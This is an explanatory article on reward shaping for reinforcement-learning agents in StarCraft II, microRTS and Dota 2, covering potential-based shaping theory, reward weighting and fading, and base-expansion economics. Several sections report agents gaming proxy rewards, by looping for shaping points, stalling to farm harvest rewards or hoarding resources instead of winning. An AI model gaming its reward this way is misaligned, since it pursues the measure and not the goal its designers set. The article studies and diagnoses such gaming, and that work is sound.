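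Starting from easier opponents was also less useful than before. An agent that continued training from the level 7 version did poorly against the cheating players, and in some cases got worse. The researchers had more success training from scratch.

The macro-actions were probably essential to these results. On the same kind of machine, Liu and colleagues trained a scaled-down copy of AlphaStar that chose among 564 basic actions and used only the outcome reward. With random initial settings, it hardly ever received a positive signal, so they first taught it to imitate human games, which got it to a 15% win rate at level 1. Three days of reinforcement learning raised this to 74%, but the agent still won only 8% of games at level 3 and none at level 7. An outcome reward can be enough when a few dozen sensible actions cover the game, but it falls far short when the agent has to assemble those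 actions itself.

### What remains of the third and fourth premises

Feedback at every step makes it easy for agents to learn to keep workers on the minerals, but in 2017 it didn't make increasing income easy to learn, even though the agents were rewarded for every mineral, faced no enemy and had 600 million decisions to practise. These results only partly support the argument for learning intermediate goals first, which assumed that such feedback makes gathering easy to learn.

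The Nanjing agents learned to build up an economy. With the handcrafted reward, they produced workers until they had nearly enough, then switched to soldiers, then attacked. This was easier than in 2017 for two reasons. The agents earned a point for a new worker before it brought in any minerals, and they could order one with a single macro-action. Rewarding resource gathering is therefore a more plausible solution if the reward is for the investment itself, but then the designer has to know how much investment is right. Sixteen workers was a good target only because the agent would never have a second base.

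It also assumed that an agent that gathers well is close to one that wins. The 2017 agents don't test this, because they never gathered well. The level 2 experiment is better evidence against the assumption, since that agent could already fight and still passed up attacks while it raised its score. The level 9 games also count against it, since the opponent received extra resources and still lost 97% of the time to an agent with one base and two kinds of soldier. However, these opponents follow scripts, and Liu and colleagues concede that the agent would find it hard to beat a player who knew its single tactic and prepared for it.

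The 2017 agents failed with both rewards, so the reward may not have been what held them back. Liu and colleagues blame part of the failure on the mouse-like controls, which forced the agent to find each unit on the screen before giving it an order. A stronger agent might learn to gather from a resource reward and then learn to win much sooner once the reward changed to the outcome. Testing this would require training two groups of agents with the same network, actions and number of games, one on resources first and the other on the outcome throughout, which neither team did.

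A test of the two rewards would also need a game in which the agent can expand. The Nanjing group removed second bases for simplicity, so we can't tell from their agents' win rates whether either reward can teach an agent when to expand, the decision that depends most on what the opponent is hiding.

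## Shaping rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

The agent that Pang and colleagues trained on the Blizzard score passed up chances to attack because the extra reward had changed which policy was best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward, called potential-based shaping, that leaves the best policy unchanged however badly the designer chooses the proxy. The designer gives every situation a score and adds the change in that score to the agent's reward at each step.

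### The theorem and why it holds

The score of a situation s is its potential, Φ(s). When the agent moves from s to the next situation s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's existing discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

We can see why by adding up the extra rewards over a whole game. Suppose the game passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_T after T steps. With discounting, the extra rewards contribute

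[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every other potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a game can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent has no influence over the starting position, so shaping shifts the return of every game from that position by the same amount, and the difference in average return between any two policies stays the same.

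The sum works from the middle of a game too. From situation s onwards, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s), and the agent can no longer change s when it chooses its next action. For any policy, therefore, the value function with shaping is

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, Klassen (2016) points out that the theorem also covers nearly optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return with shaping also falls exactly 0.05 short without it.

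Klassen also shows how other kinds of extra reward can go wrong. A cyclist loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forwards now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains a point each time it goes forwards and back. Doing this for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, a step back loses an extra 3 points and the loop gains nothing. Researchers ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Similarly, a StarCraft agent that earns a bonus for starting a new base can collect it repeatedly by cancelling the building and starting it again.

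Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without the potential form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a reward may still be harmless in the task at hand. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* makes an exception for cases where the designer knows more about the task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. So the points that Pang and colleagues gave for workers and soldiers weren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but that doesn't prove they did any damage.

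### Five steps, with and without a new base

For example, suppose Φ is the agent's lead in unspent minerals divided by 1,000, and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. The agent starts with a lead of 200 minerals and mines 300 per step, while the opponent's unspent minerals stay constant. In one game the agent spends 400 minerals on a new base during the second step, and in the other it only saves.

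| Step | Lead if it expands | Extra reward | Lead if it saves | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | | 200 | |
| 1 | 500 | +0.3 | 500 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 400 (buys the base) | −0.1 | 800 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 700 | +0.3 | 1,100 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 1,200 (the base adds income) | +0.5 | 1,400 | +0.3 |
| 5 | game ends, Φ = 0 | −1.2 | game ends, Φ = 0 | −1.4 |
| Total | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |

At the second step, the agent gets 0.4 less extra reward for buying the base than for saving. It makes up the difference by the end, partly through higher income and partly because it has a smaller lead to give up when the game is over. The extra reward totals −0.2 in both games, which is the starting potential with its sign reversed. If the agent wins the game in which it expands and loses the one in which it saves, its returns are 0.8 and −1.2, which differ by 2, the same as the difference between +1 and −1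 without the extra reward.

Both totals would still equal the negative of the starting potential if the potential were ten times larger or counted minerals the agent had wasted. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states more generally that the ranking of policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct.

The form of the reward does matter. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based shaping with giving the agent Φ itself at every step, which would reward it for holding a lead as long as possible. A subtler mistake is to leave out γ and give Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to an agent that discounts future rewards. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the potential-based reward at every step. With a γ of 0.99, a steady lead of 500 minerals adds 0.005 per step, or nearly 0.5 over 300 steps after discounting. A win 300 steps away is worth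 only 0.05 after discounting, so the agent would do better to keep its minerals.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover the Blizzard score

Vinyals and colleagues paid their 2017 agents the change in the Blizzard score, which looks very much like potential-based shaping with the score as Φ. If B(s) is the score and we ignore discounting, the rewards over a game add up to

B(s_T) − B(s₀)

The starting score is fixed, but the final score remains in the total reward because nothing subtracts it when the game ends. The agent also received no outcome reward for the shaping to supplement, so its only task was to finish with the highest score it could.

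The designer would need to correct both of these departures. If the designer added the outcome reward but left the final score in place, a win would be worth one point more than a draw, while a single trip by one worker brings in five minerals and so five points. If the designer removed the final score but still left out the outcome reward, every game would add up to −B(s₀), and all policies would be equally good. With both corrections, the Blizzard score becomes a legitimate potential, and an agent can't gain in the long run by hoarding.

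### When the opponent is learning too

The original theorem covers a single agent in a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible outcome. An opponent with a fixed policy counts as part of the environment. If the opponent is also learning, though, no single policy is best, because the best policy against one opponent may lose to another.

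The usual goal is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. Their proof holds the other players' policies fixed and sums one player's extra rewards along a game, as above. Each player's best response to the others stays the same, so the equilibria do too, even if only some players receive shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result in a different way, and added that any other form of extra reward changes the equilibria in some game.

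Shaping can still change which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small cooperative game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The researchers trained pairs of agents 100 times under each condition.

Without shaping, the agents settled on the best equilibrium, worth 10, in 72% of cases. A potential that was higher along the path to cooperation raised this to 100%. A potential that was higher where the agents failed to match lowered it to zero, but those agents took the safe route, which is an equilibrium of the original game. The agents learned to mismatch repeatedly, losing 10 each time, only under a reward that was given for entering particular states and was not derived from a potential.

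Ending at a different equilibrium is less of a worry in StarCraft, because one player's win is the other's loss. Lu and colleagues note that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected result. But equilibrium strategies can still differ in how well they do against an opponent who makes mistakes, and an agent isn't guaranteed to reach any of them. A player's lead over the opponent is a convenient potential because one player's lead is the other's deficit, so the two players' extra rewards cancel at every step and the game stays zero-sum during training.

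### Potentials that use hidden facts

A reward based on the resource lead depends on the opponent's resources, which the agent can't see. We therefore need to know whether the theorem still holds when the potential depends on hidden information.

Published extensions come close to covering this case. Devlin and Kudenko say their argument carries over to games with hidden information if the potential depends on the agent's observations. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also describes the framework as extending to such problems. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the result for potentials that depend on the whole history of situations the agent has visited.

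Shaping also leaves the best strategy unchanged when the potential depends on facts hidden from the agent. The cancellation is arithmetic on the numbers Φ(s₀), Φ(s₁) and so on, so it works in every possible game whether or not the agent knows them. Averaged over many games, shaping lowers the return of every policy, including those that can use only what the agent has seen, by the average starting potential. The potential may also depend on a secret plan that the opponent chooses before the game begins, provided that the agent's actions don't influence that choice.

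However, the agent must not receive the shaping reward as an input. Some designs feed the last reward back into the network, and a sudden drop in the lead's potential would reveal that the opponent's bank had grown. The agent would learn to rely on information it won't have in a real match.

Hidden potentials also make the reward noisier. If the opponent spends 400 minerals out of sight, the agent gains 0.4 for whatever it was doing at the time. This evens out by the end of the game, but until then training can credit the gain to the wrong action. A designer can reduce the problem by giving the value function the hidden information during training, since the agent doesn't need the value function to play.

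The potential can change while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the guarantee still holds if the designer subtracts the potential that the state had when the agent arrived. If s had a potential of 0.3 when the agent reached it, the next step must subtract 0.3, even if an update has since raised the potential to 0.4. This lets a designer use a learned potential, such as a network that predicts the winner, and keep improving it.

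Potentials that depend on actions need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that researchers proposed a way to convert any extra reward into a potential over situations, actions and time, but others later showed that the conversion can change the best policy.

### Games that run out of time

Setting the potential to zero at the end is the condition that a designer is most likely to break by accident. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before, and that no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. A designer will probably remember this for wins and losses, but a time limit is easier to forget because the program stops and the last situation looks like any other.

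Suppose the agent in the example saves 1,400 minerals and then time runs out, which counts as a draw with an outcome reward of 0. If the program doesn't subtract the final potential, the agent's return is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, compared with 0.8 for expanding and winning. The best policy is then to save minerals and stall until time runs out. Time limits are common in this research. The 2017 agents' games stopped after 30 minutes, and *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes games that stop at 2,048 turns with a reward of 0 for both players. A designer who adds shaping to such a game has to set the potential to zero when time runs out, as at any other ending.

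Training algorithms also cut games into short stretches, such as the 40 decisions that the 2017 agents learned from. The game continues after these cuts, so the designer should leave the potential unchanged there. The algorithm uses V′, the value function with shaping, to estimate the rewards after the cut. V′ is lower than V by exactly the potential at that point, so an accurate value function cancels the leftover potential.

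Without discounting, the theorem also requires every game to end eventually, which a time limit ensures. In a task that never ends, discounting can replace this requirement, because γᵀ shrinks the leftover potential term towards zero as long as the potential is bounded.

### No promise of faster learning

The theorem is about which policy is best, not how soon an agent will find it. It also implies that, over whole games, shaping can't make a losing policy with a strong economy score higher than a losing policy that does nothing. An agent that loses every game has a return of −1 − Φ(s₀) whether it gathered 10,000 minerals or none. An extra reward that gave the strong economy a higher return could change the best policy, which the potential form rules out.

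Shaping also leaves the signal used in policy-gradient training, the return minus the value, unchanged if the algorithm uses full returns and its value function is accurate. This is because shaping lowers both the return and the value by Φ(s).

Shaping still helps some agents in practice because their value functions are inaccurate early in training. Suppose an agent learns from short stretches of play, as the 2017 agents did, and its value function is still zero everywhere. With shaping and no discounting, its return for a stretch is the change in Φ, so it learns to raise Φ even before it has won a game. The correction at the end of the game affects what the agent learns about the opening only gradually, through the value function. Until then, the agent acts as if minerals were valuable in themselves. If this leads to some wins before the correction arrives, the agent can start learning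 from the outcome reward. Otherwise, its preference for minerals should fade, leaving it no closer to winning than when it started.

Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for an agent that keeps a table of action values, shaping has exactly the same effect as adding each situation's potential to the table's starting values. Devlin and Kudenko extended his proof to several agents learning at once. The equivalence requires that the potential stay fixed during training and that the agent choose by comparing action values. On this account, shaping is a first guess at the value function, and a bad guess slows learning.

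The resource lead is a poor estimate of the value of expanding. Until the value function has learned that the 0.4 spent on a base is recovered later, the agent will avoid new bases, just as it would with a plain reward for unspent minerals. Using the Blizzard score as the potential removes that penalty but adds no early incentive to expand.

### The ideal potential

If shaping is a first guess at the value function, the best potential should be the value function of the best policy, usually written V\*. Klassen notes that with Φ = V\* the best achievable value with shaping is zero in every situation, which makes learning easy. The total reward for one step is then

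r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

Averaged over random outcomes, this reward is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent could play perfectly by choosing the action with the highest average reward on the next step.

In the earlier example, an expansion raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, an effect that takes thousands of games to detect from results alone. The position has a value of 0.04 if the agent plays the best move, which is to expand. With V\* as the potential, the agent immediately receives a shaping reward of 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 for expanding, or 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 for not expanding. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) calls this kind of gain in credit assignment the under-appreciated advantage of potential-based shaping.

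In simple tasks a designer can write down a decent approximation of V\*. One of Ng and colleagues' test problems, which Klassen describes, is a grid where an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, losing a point for every step. If the whole route takes about t steps and the agent has n flags, a reasonable potential is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The route has five legs. The agent has finished n of them and is on average halfway through the next, so the formula estimates the steps remaining. The estimate works because reaching each flag always completes another fifth of the route to the goal.

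A new base in StarCraft has no such fixed worth. Suppose that after expanding at three minutes, the agent wins 60% of its games if the opponent has also expanded, but only 30% if the opponent is rushing. With no draws, V\* is 0.2 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. The agent's minerals, workers and buildings are identical in both. The opponent's bank is also identical if it spent the same amount on a base in the first case as on soldiers in the second. A potential based on resources gives both positions the same score. To distinguish them, it would have to account for what the opponent is doing.

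Under the theorem, a potential that includes the opponent's plan, taken from the game software, still leaves the best strategy unchanged, but the agent can no longer judge every action by the next step's reward. Sending a worker to scout doesn't change the opponent's plan, so the potential doesn't rise when the agent discovers the plan. The next step's reward reflects only the lost mining. Scouting helps later, when the agent makes a better decision, so the agent again has to learn the value of scouting from delayed rewards.

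Looking one step ahead is enough to choose correctly only if the potential equals the value of the position given what the agent knows. To calculate that value, a designer would need the probability of each plan the opponent might have, given what the agent has seen, and the result of playing as well as possible from that position. A designer who could build this perfect intermediate reward could therefore already work out when to expand, by comparing the values with and without the new base.

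Cruder potentials can still help with decisions where the economy is a good guide to a state's value. The early expansion isn't one of them, since Erickson and Buro found that the economy in the first five minutes barely predicts the winner.

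## Choosing, weighting and fading an intermediate reward

Several strong agents for strategy games learned from extra rewards that don't have the potential form. Their designers rewarded events such as gathering a resource or destroying a tower and never subtracted the reward later, so the best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same. The designer also has to decide how much each event is worth compared with winning. An agent learns little from a reward that is too small next to the wins and losses, and it pursues one that is too large instead of trying to win.

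### Ten points for a win, one for a harvest

microRTS is a small open-source strategy game for research. Two players share a grid on which workers harvest a single kind of resource, bases produce workers, and barracks produce light, heavy and ranged soldiers. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, adapted it for reinforcement learning and trained agents with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
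|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | +10, 0 or −10 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Producing a soldier | +4 |
| Each valid attack action | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

A draw means time runs out while both players still have units, according to *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023), which uses the same game and the same three values.

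With only the first two rows, an agent that wins quickly after 15 harvests earns 10 + 15 = 25, while an agent that stalls until time runs out and harvests 40 resources earns 40. If a harvest pays w instead of 1, winning earns more only when 10 + 15w > 40w, so w must be below 0.4. If the stalling agent has enough time and resources for 100 harvests, the limit falls to about 0.12.

A very small w has a different problem. At 0.01, 15 extra harvests add 0.15 to the return. An untrained agent that loses half its games and survives to a draw in the other half, mostly by luck, sees its return jump by 10 from one game to the next. To detect the 0.15 from the totals alone would take about 8,500 games with the extra harvests and as many without. (If the agent loses every single game, even a tiny payment can guide it, because nothing else distinguishes one game from another. The trouble starts when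 results begin to vary.)

Raising the reward for winning would have the same effect as lowering w. Huang and colleagues avoided very large rewards because, anecdotally, these make learning worse.

### What discounting does to the sum

The totals of 25 and 40 are undiscounted, but the discount factor in these experiments was 0.99. Suppose the agent harvests one resource every 20 steps and either wins at step 300 or stalls until step 800.

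| | From harvests | From the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick win, no discounting | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Stalled draw, no discounting | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Quick win, discounted | 4.27 | 0.49 | 4.76 |
| Stalled draw, discounted | 4.49 | 0 | 4.49 |

Discounting puts the quick win slightly ahead of the stalled game, because the stalled game's last 25 harvests add only 0.22. But it also shrinks the reward for winning to a tenth of the quick game's total. An agent that never wins but harvests every 18 steps instead of every 20 collects 5.04, more than the winner.

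An agent that can win immediately gets 10 for doing so, while harvesting forever at the earlier pace is worth only 4.49. Stalling would be worth more only if the agent harvested at least once every nine steps or made up the difference with rewards for soldiers and attacks. So with these weights, an agent has good reason to take an immediate win but very little reason to work towards one from the opening.

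Huang and colleagues warn that an agent can gain more shaped reward through other good behaviour than by winning, and they say they picked the weights by hand with very little tuning. Their best agent still won 91% of its games on one map against 13 older programs, so flawed weights don't prevent success in a small game.

### How OpenAI paid for progress in Dota 2

The largest experiment with this kind of reward is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold to buy equipment. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list about twenty events that earned or cost the agent reward, including these:

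| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | +0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | +0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

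The penalty for killing an enemy keeps the total reward from being too high, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience.

Several details make these weights less dangerous than the harvesting example suggests. They do reward a barracks more than a win, and the same is true of about 830 gold per hero.

OpenAI Five was rewarded when a hero gained gold and not penalized when the hero spent it, so it had no reason to hoard. It also had few chances to invest badly, because scripts decided what equipment each hero bought and in what order. It therefore provides little evidence about whether rewarding income can teach an agent how to spend it.

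The designers also made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If all ten heroes gain 1,000 gold, each earns 6 for its own gold and loses 6 for the enemies' average. In microRTS, the same rule would give a stalling agent nothing for its 40 harvests if the opponent had also made 40. But the agent could still earn reward by building up a lead in harvests and then holding it.

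Finally, every reward except the one for winning shrank during the game. At time T, Berner and colleagues multiplied it by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

They did this because heroes grow so powerful that the end of a game produces far more reward than the beginning, and the opening would otherwise have little influence on training. The rule also discourages stalling. Destroying a barracks after 30 minutes gives a reward of 1.3 instead of 6, and after 45 minutes a team needs a lead of about 8,300 gold per hero, ten times the original figure, to match the reward for a win.

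The team modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, without its guarantee, and considered the extra payments important for successful training. They also ran a small test without them. An agent trained only on the result learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, which surprised them, though it needed far more games than one with the full reward. On a skill scale where random play scores 0 and the scripted opponent about 100, it reached 155. (The version that beat the champions scored 254, but it had vastly more training.)

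The two agents in this test also discounted future rewards differently. With the full reward, a win 20 minutes away was worth about 0.006, the same as one unit of gold, so the agent learned the opening almost entirely from the intermediate rewards. For the agent rewarded only for the result, the researchers lengthened the horizon from three minutes to an hour. This agent played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, as we would expect if credit for a win spreads backwards slowly.

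Dota 2 may also suit this method better than StarCraft does. Both teams have a steady stream of computer-controlled soldiers that march on the enemy base without orders, so a game between two untrained teams can still produce a winner, while a StarCraft game between two untrained players would end in a draw.

### Separating the explorer from the learner

A shaped reward leads the agent into situations it would rarely reach by chance, and it also teaches the agent what to value once there. Only the second effect causes the bias. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, therefore separated the two effects by training two agents on the same games. A helper learns from the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from the sparse one. At first the helper chooses 95% of the actions, but its share later falls steadily to zero, leaving the main agent to play alone.

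Early on, the main agent learns mostly from moves it didn't choose. The training algorithm corrects for this by weighting each move by the main agent's probability of choosing it, divided by the probability under the policy that chose it. If the helper chose a move that it makes 40% of the time and the main agent would make 20% of the time, the move counts half.

Huang and Ontañón tried this on three tasks in microRTS. One rewarded each attack, one rewarded each soldier produced, and the third was a full game against an opponent that moved at random but favored attacking and harvesting. With short guidance, the helper dominated for 800,000 steps and faded out over another million. With long guidance, it dominated for two million steps and faded out over another seven million. The table gives the average sparse reward over ten runs.

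| Training | Attacks | Soldiers | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short guidance | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

In the full game, a score of 1 would mean winning every time. The score of 0.52 is by far the best in its column, but it is fragile. Both guidance rows use an extra rule that skips updates when a batch of play contains no reward. Without that rule, long guidance scored only 0.11, though Huang and Ontañón call the evidence for the rule inconclusive.

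On the soldier task, agents trained on the shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before they produced any soldiers, because the rewards for harvesting were easy to get. In a recorded game, one of them had three soldiers at time step 1,410. An agent with short guidance harvested and produced soldiers at the same time, and had three by step 890. If an enemy had attacked at step 1,000, the first agent would have had plenty of resources but almost no defence.

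Agents that had long guidance went back to harvesting everything first. The main agent had never been rewarded for harvesting, but it had learned from millions of moves by a helper that had. Short guidance failed at the full game, probably because it ended before the main agent had learned how to win. The designer therefore still has to strike a balance, but in the length of the guidance instead of the size of the rewards. And if the helper never happens to win, the main agent has no wins to learn from.

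### Fading the payments out

A simpler method is to keep one agent and change its reward as it improves. Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, did this with RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the game's annual competition. RAISocketAI had separate value functions for a shaped reward much like the one in Gym-μRTS, for the result, and for its lead in units weighted by their cost. For each reward, training computed the advantage A, an estimate of the return minus the value, and added up the three:

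A = w₁·A(shaped) + w₂·A(result) + w₃·A(units)

w₁ was large at the start, and w₂ dominated by the end. With three value functions, each could keep predicting the same reward while the weights changed. A single value function would have learned to predict one mixture of rewards and become inaccurate each time the mixture changed.

The first version won 91% of its games against the programs in the Gym-μRTS benchmark, but only 20% against CoacAI, the 2020 competition winner. Goodfriend then trained it further in three rounds, with the reward in the last two based mainly on the game's result. It finished at 98% overall and about 90% against both CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner. The reward can't explain all of the improvement, because in these rounds the agent also practised against the programs it had to beat.

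Goodfriend used a different schedule when moving the trained agent to unfamiliar maps. Training began by rewarding only the game's result, then blended in the shaped reward, and ended with the result alone again. This makes sense for an agent that can already win some games, because the result gives it useful feedback from the start. On one large map, its win rate rose from below 10% to above 90%.

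Fading out the intermediate reward works only if the agent can win by the time that reward reaches zero. Suppose the agent has learned to gather resources and defend itself, but draws every game. Without the intermediate reward, constant draws give it nothing to learn from, so it will keep gathering as before. It is also less likely to discover an attack by chance if random exploration is reduced towards the end of training, which is the usual practice and the one Goodfriend followed.

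The weights can respond to the agent's performance instead of following a schedule. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (2023) describes adjusting the shaped reward during training according to wins, losses and what the player sees of the opponent, and reports faster learning and higher scores.

A more exact rule appears in the work of Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*. Their microRTS agent takes orders such as "grow the economy" or "produce ranged soldiers", and it earns a separate reward for carrying out each one. They set a target of 80% success for every order. If p is the recent success rate and λ is the weight on that order's reward, each update changes the weight to

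λ + η(0.8 − p)

where η sets the size of the adjustment and fixed limits keep the weight in range. The weight rises while the agent falls short of the target and drops once the agent exceeds it, so the reward for an order doesn't keep growing in influence after the agent has learned to follow it.

An agent trained this way won 34% of its decided games against RAISocketAI, which it had not met in training, compared with 1% for an ordinary agent with the same amount of training. Leenders and colleagues trained each kind of agent only once and tested them on one map, so another training run might give a different gap. Their agent also received rewards for resources and soldiers in addition to the reward for the game's result. The rule sets only the weight of the orders, so the designer must still decide how much to reward harvesting relative to winning.

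### Grading the result

All of these methods add rewards during the game. Xu, Kuang and colleagues (2018), in *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft*, kept a single reward at the end and made it more informative. Their agent, LastOrder, played the original StarCraft and chose 250 to 400 high-level actions per game, such as opening a new base or launching a particular attack. In place of +1 or −1 it received

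r = γᵗ · (own score − enemy score) / max(own score, enemy score)

where t depends on how long the game lasted and the scores are StarCraft's own ratings of each player's units, buildings and resources. Leaving aside the time factor, an agent that loses with 1,000 points to the enemy's 5,000 gets −0.8, and one that loses with 4,000 to 5,000 gets −0.2. With the plain result, both get −1 and the agent can't tell that it came closer the second time. The time factor also makes a late defeat less bad than an early one.

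The graded reward mattered most against Ximp, a program that defends heavily at first and later attacks with carriers, which are large, expensive warships. To beat it, an agent has to survive the carriers and then win a long game. Xu and colleagues trained LastOrder on 1,000 machines for 24 hours against Ximp and five other programs. With a plain reward of +1 or −1, its win rate against Ximp stayed at about 0%. With the graded reward, it learned to open several bases early, because Ximp does not attack early, and then to produce flying units that destroy carriers. Against Skynet, a program that does attack early, it learned to build defences and soldiers first.

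So a single reward at the end of the game was enough to teach LastOrder to expand against one opponent and defend against another, as long as the reward distinguished bad defeats from narrow ones. But LastOrder had the advantage of playing the same few programs repeatedly. In a 2018 competition with some new opponents, a version trained against 28 programs came 11th out of 25.

Grading the result has its own bias, because the formula doesn't include who won. Again leaving out the time factor, suppose an agent can choose between a cautious plan that always loses narrowly, for −0.1, and a bold attack that wins 40% of the time for +0.9 and otherwise loses for −0.9. The attack averages −0.18, so the agent chooses the plan that always loses. A rush that uses few resources could even win the game with the lower score and earn a negative reward. A designer could prevent this by giving every win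 +1 and grading only defeats, as long as every defeat is worth less than a win. Even then, an agent may give up a small chance of winning to lose by less.

### Signs that the proxy has taken over

The clearest warning sign is a training reward that rises while the win rate doesn't. Huang and colleagues found that, in almost all their experiments, repeated runs ended with nearly the same shaped return but sometimes drastically different win-loss records. They also compared two ways of controlling the units. Agents using one method got a much higher shaped return by building more barracks, producing more soldiers and harvesting with three workers, but their match results were about the same as those of agents using the other method. The researchers could see this because they recorded match results separately from the training reward.

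Long games are another sign that an agent is pursuing the intermediate reward instead of the win, especially against a weak opponent. In a recorded full game from the action-guidance experiments, an agent trained on the shaped reward had workers, barracks and soldiers but still hadn't beaten its nearly random opponent at time step 6,000. A guided agent was about to win at step 440. A long game against a strong opponent may just be close. Draws are ambiguous too, since the 2017 StarCraft II agent that flew its buildings out of reach was following the outcome reward.

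If an agent is known to fight well, like the one Pang and colleagues trained on the Blizzard score, its failure to attack is harder to blame on poor fighting skill. A direct test is to start the agent beside a weak enemy base with an army that is certain to win. If it goes back to mining, the reward is the cause.

An agent can also meet an intermediate goal without the goal changing how it plays. Leenders and colleagues found that their agent satisfied the order to attack 79% of the time, almost exactly the target rate. But when they replayed games from the same moment with and without the order, the army advanced no further with it. The agent had received the order mostly in situations where it was easy to satisfy, so the success rate was already high and did not trigger an increase in the reward's weight. In the same test, orders about which soldiers to produce did change how the agent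 played. When told to build heavy soldiers instead of light ones, it always did so, and it lost all eight games against CoacAI instead of winning all eight.

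## Why the decision to expand depends on the opponent

Heavy soldiers failed against CoacAI, but they may be a good choice against another program. Whether to open a new base also depends on the opponent. The base is worth building if the opponent leaves it alone for long enough, but the player has to build it before finding out whether that will happen.

### What a new base costs and when it pays back

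A StarCraft II base normally has eight mineral patches. PiousFlea (2010), in *scientifically measuring mining speed*, found that each of the first two workers on a patch adds about 39 to 45 minerals a minute. A third adds much less and a fourth adds nothing. A base therefore brings in about 672 minerals a minute with 16 workers and 816 with 24. Another player's guide, *a treatise on the economy of scii*, gives 42 minerals per worker up to the sixteenth, and less after that because returning workers start to find their patch occupied and go looking for another.

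These figures use the game's internal minutes. At the usual "Faster" setting, 1.4 of them pass in each real minute, according to Liquipedia's *Game Speed*. In real time, each of the first 16 workers brings in about 59 minerals a minute, and each of the next eight brings in about 25.

A second base therefore adds income only if a player has more than 16 workers on minerals, because it gives the crowded workers somewhere better to mine. Suppose a Terran player has 24 workers on minerals and moves eight of them to a new base. Each of the eight goes from mining about 25 minerals a minute to 59, which adds 269 a minute in total. The base costs 400 minerals, so it earns that back 89 seconds after it opens. Construction takes 71 seconds, so the player recovers the cost 2 minutes 40 seconds after paying for the base.

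| Workers on minerals | Extra income per minute | From payment to payback |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | never, until there are more workers |
| 20 | 134 | 4 min 10 s |
| 24 | 269 | 2 min 40 s |
| 32 | 739 | 1 min 44 s |

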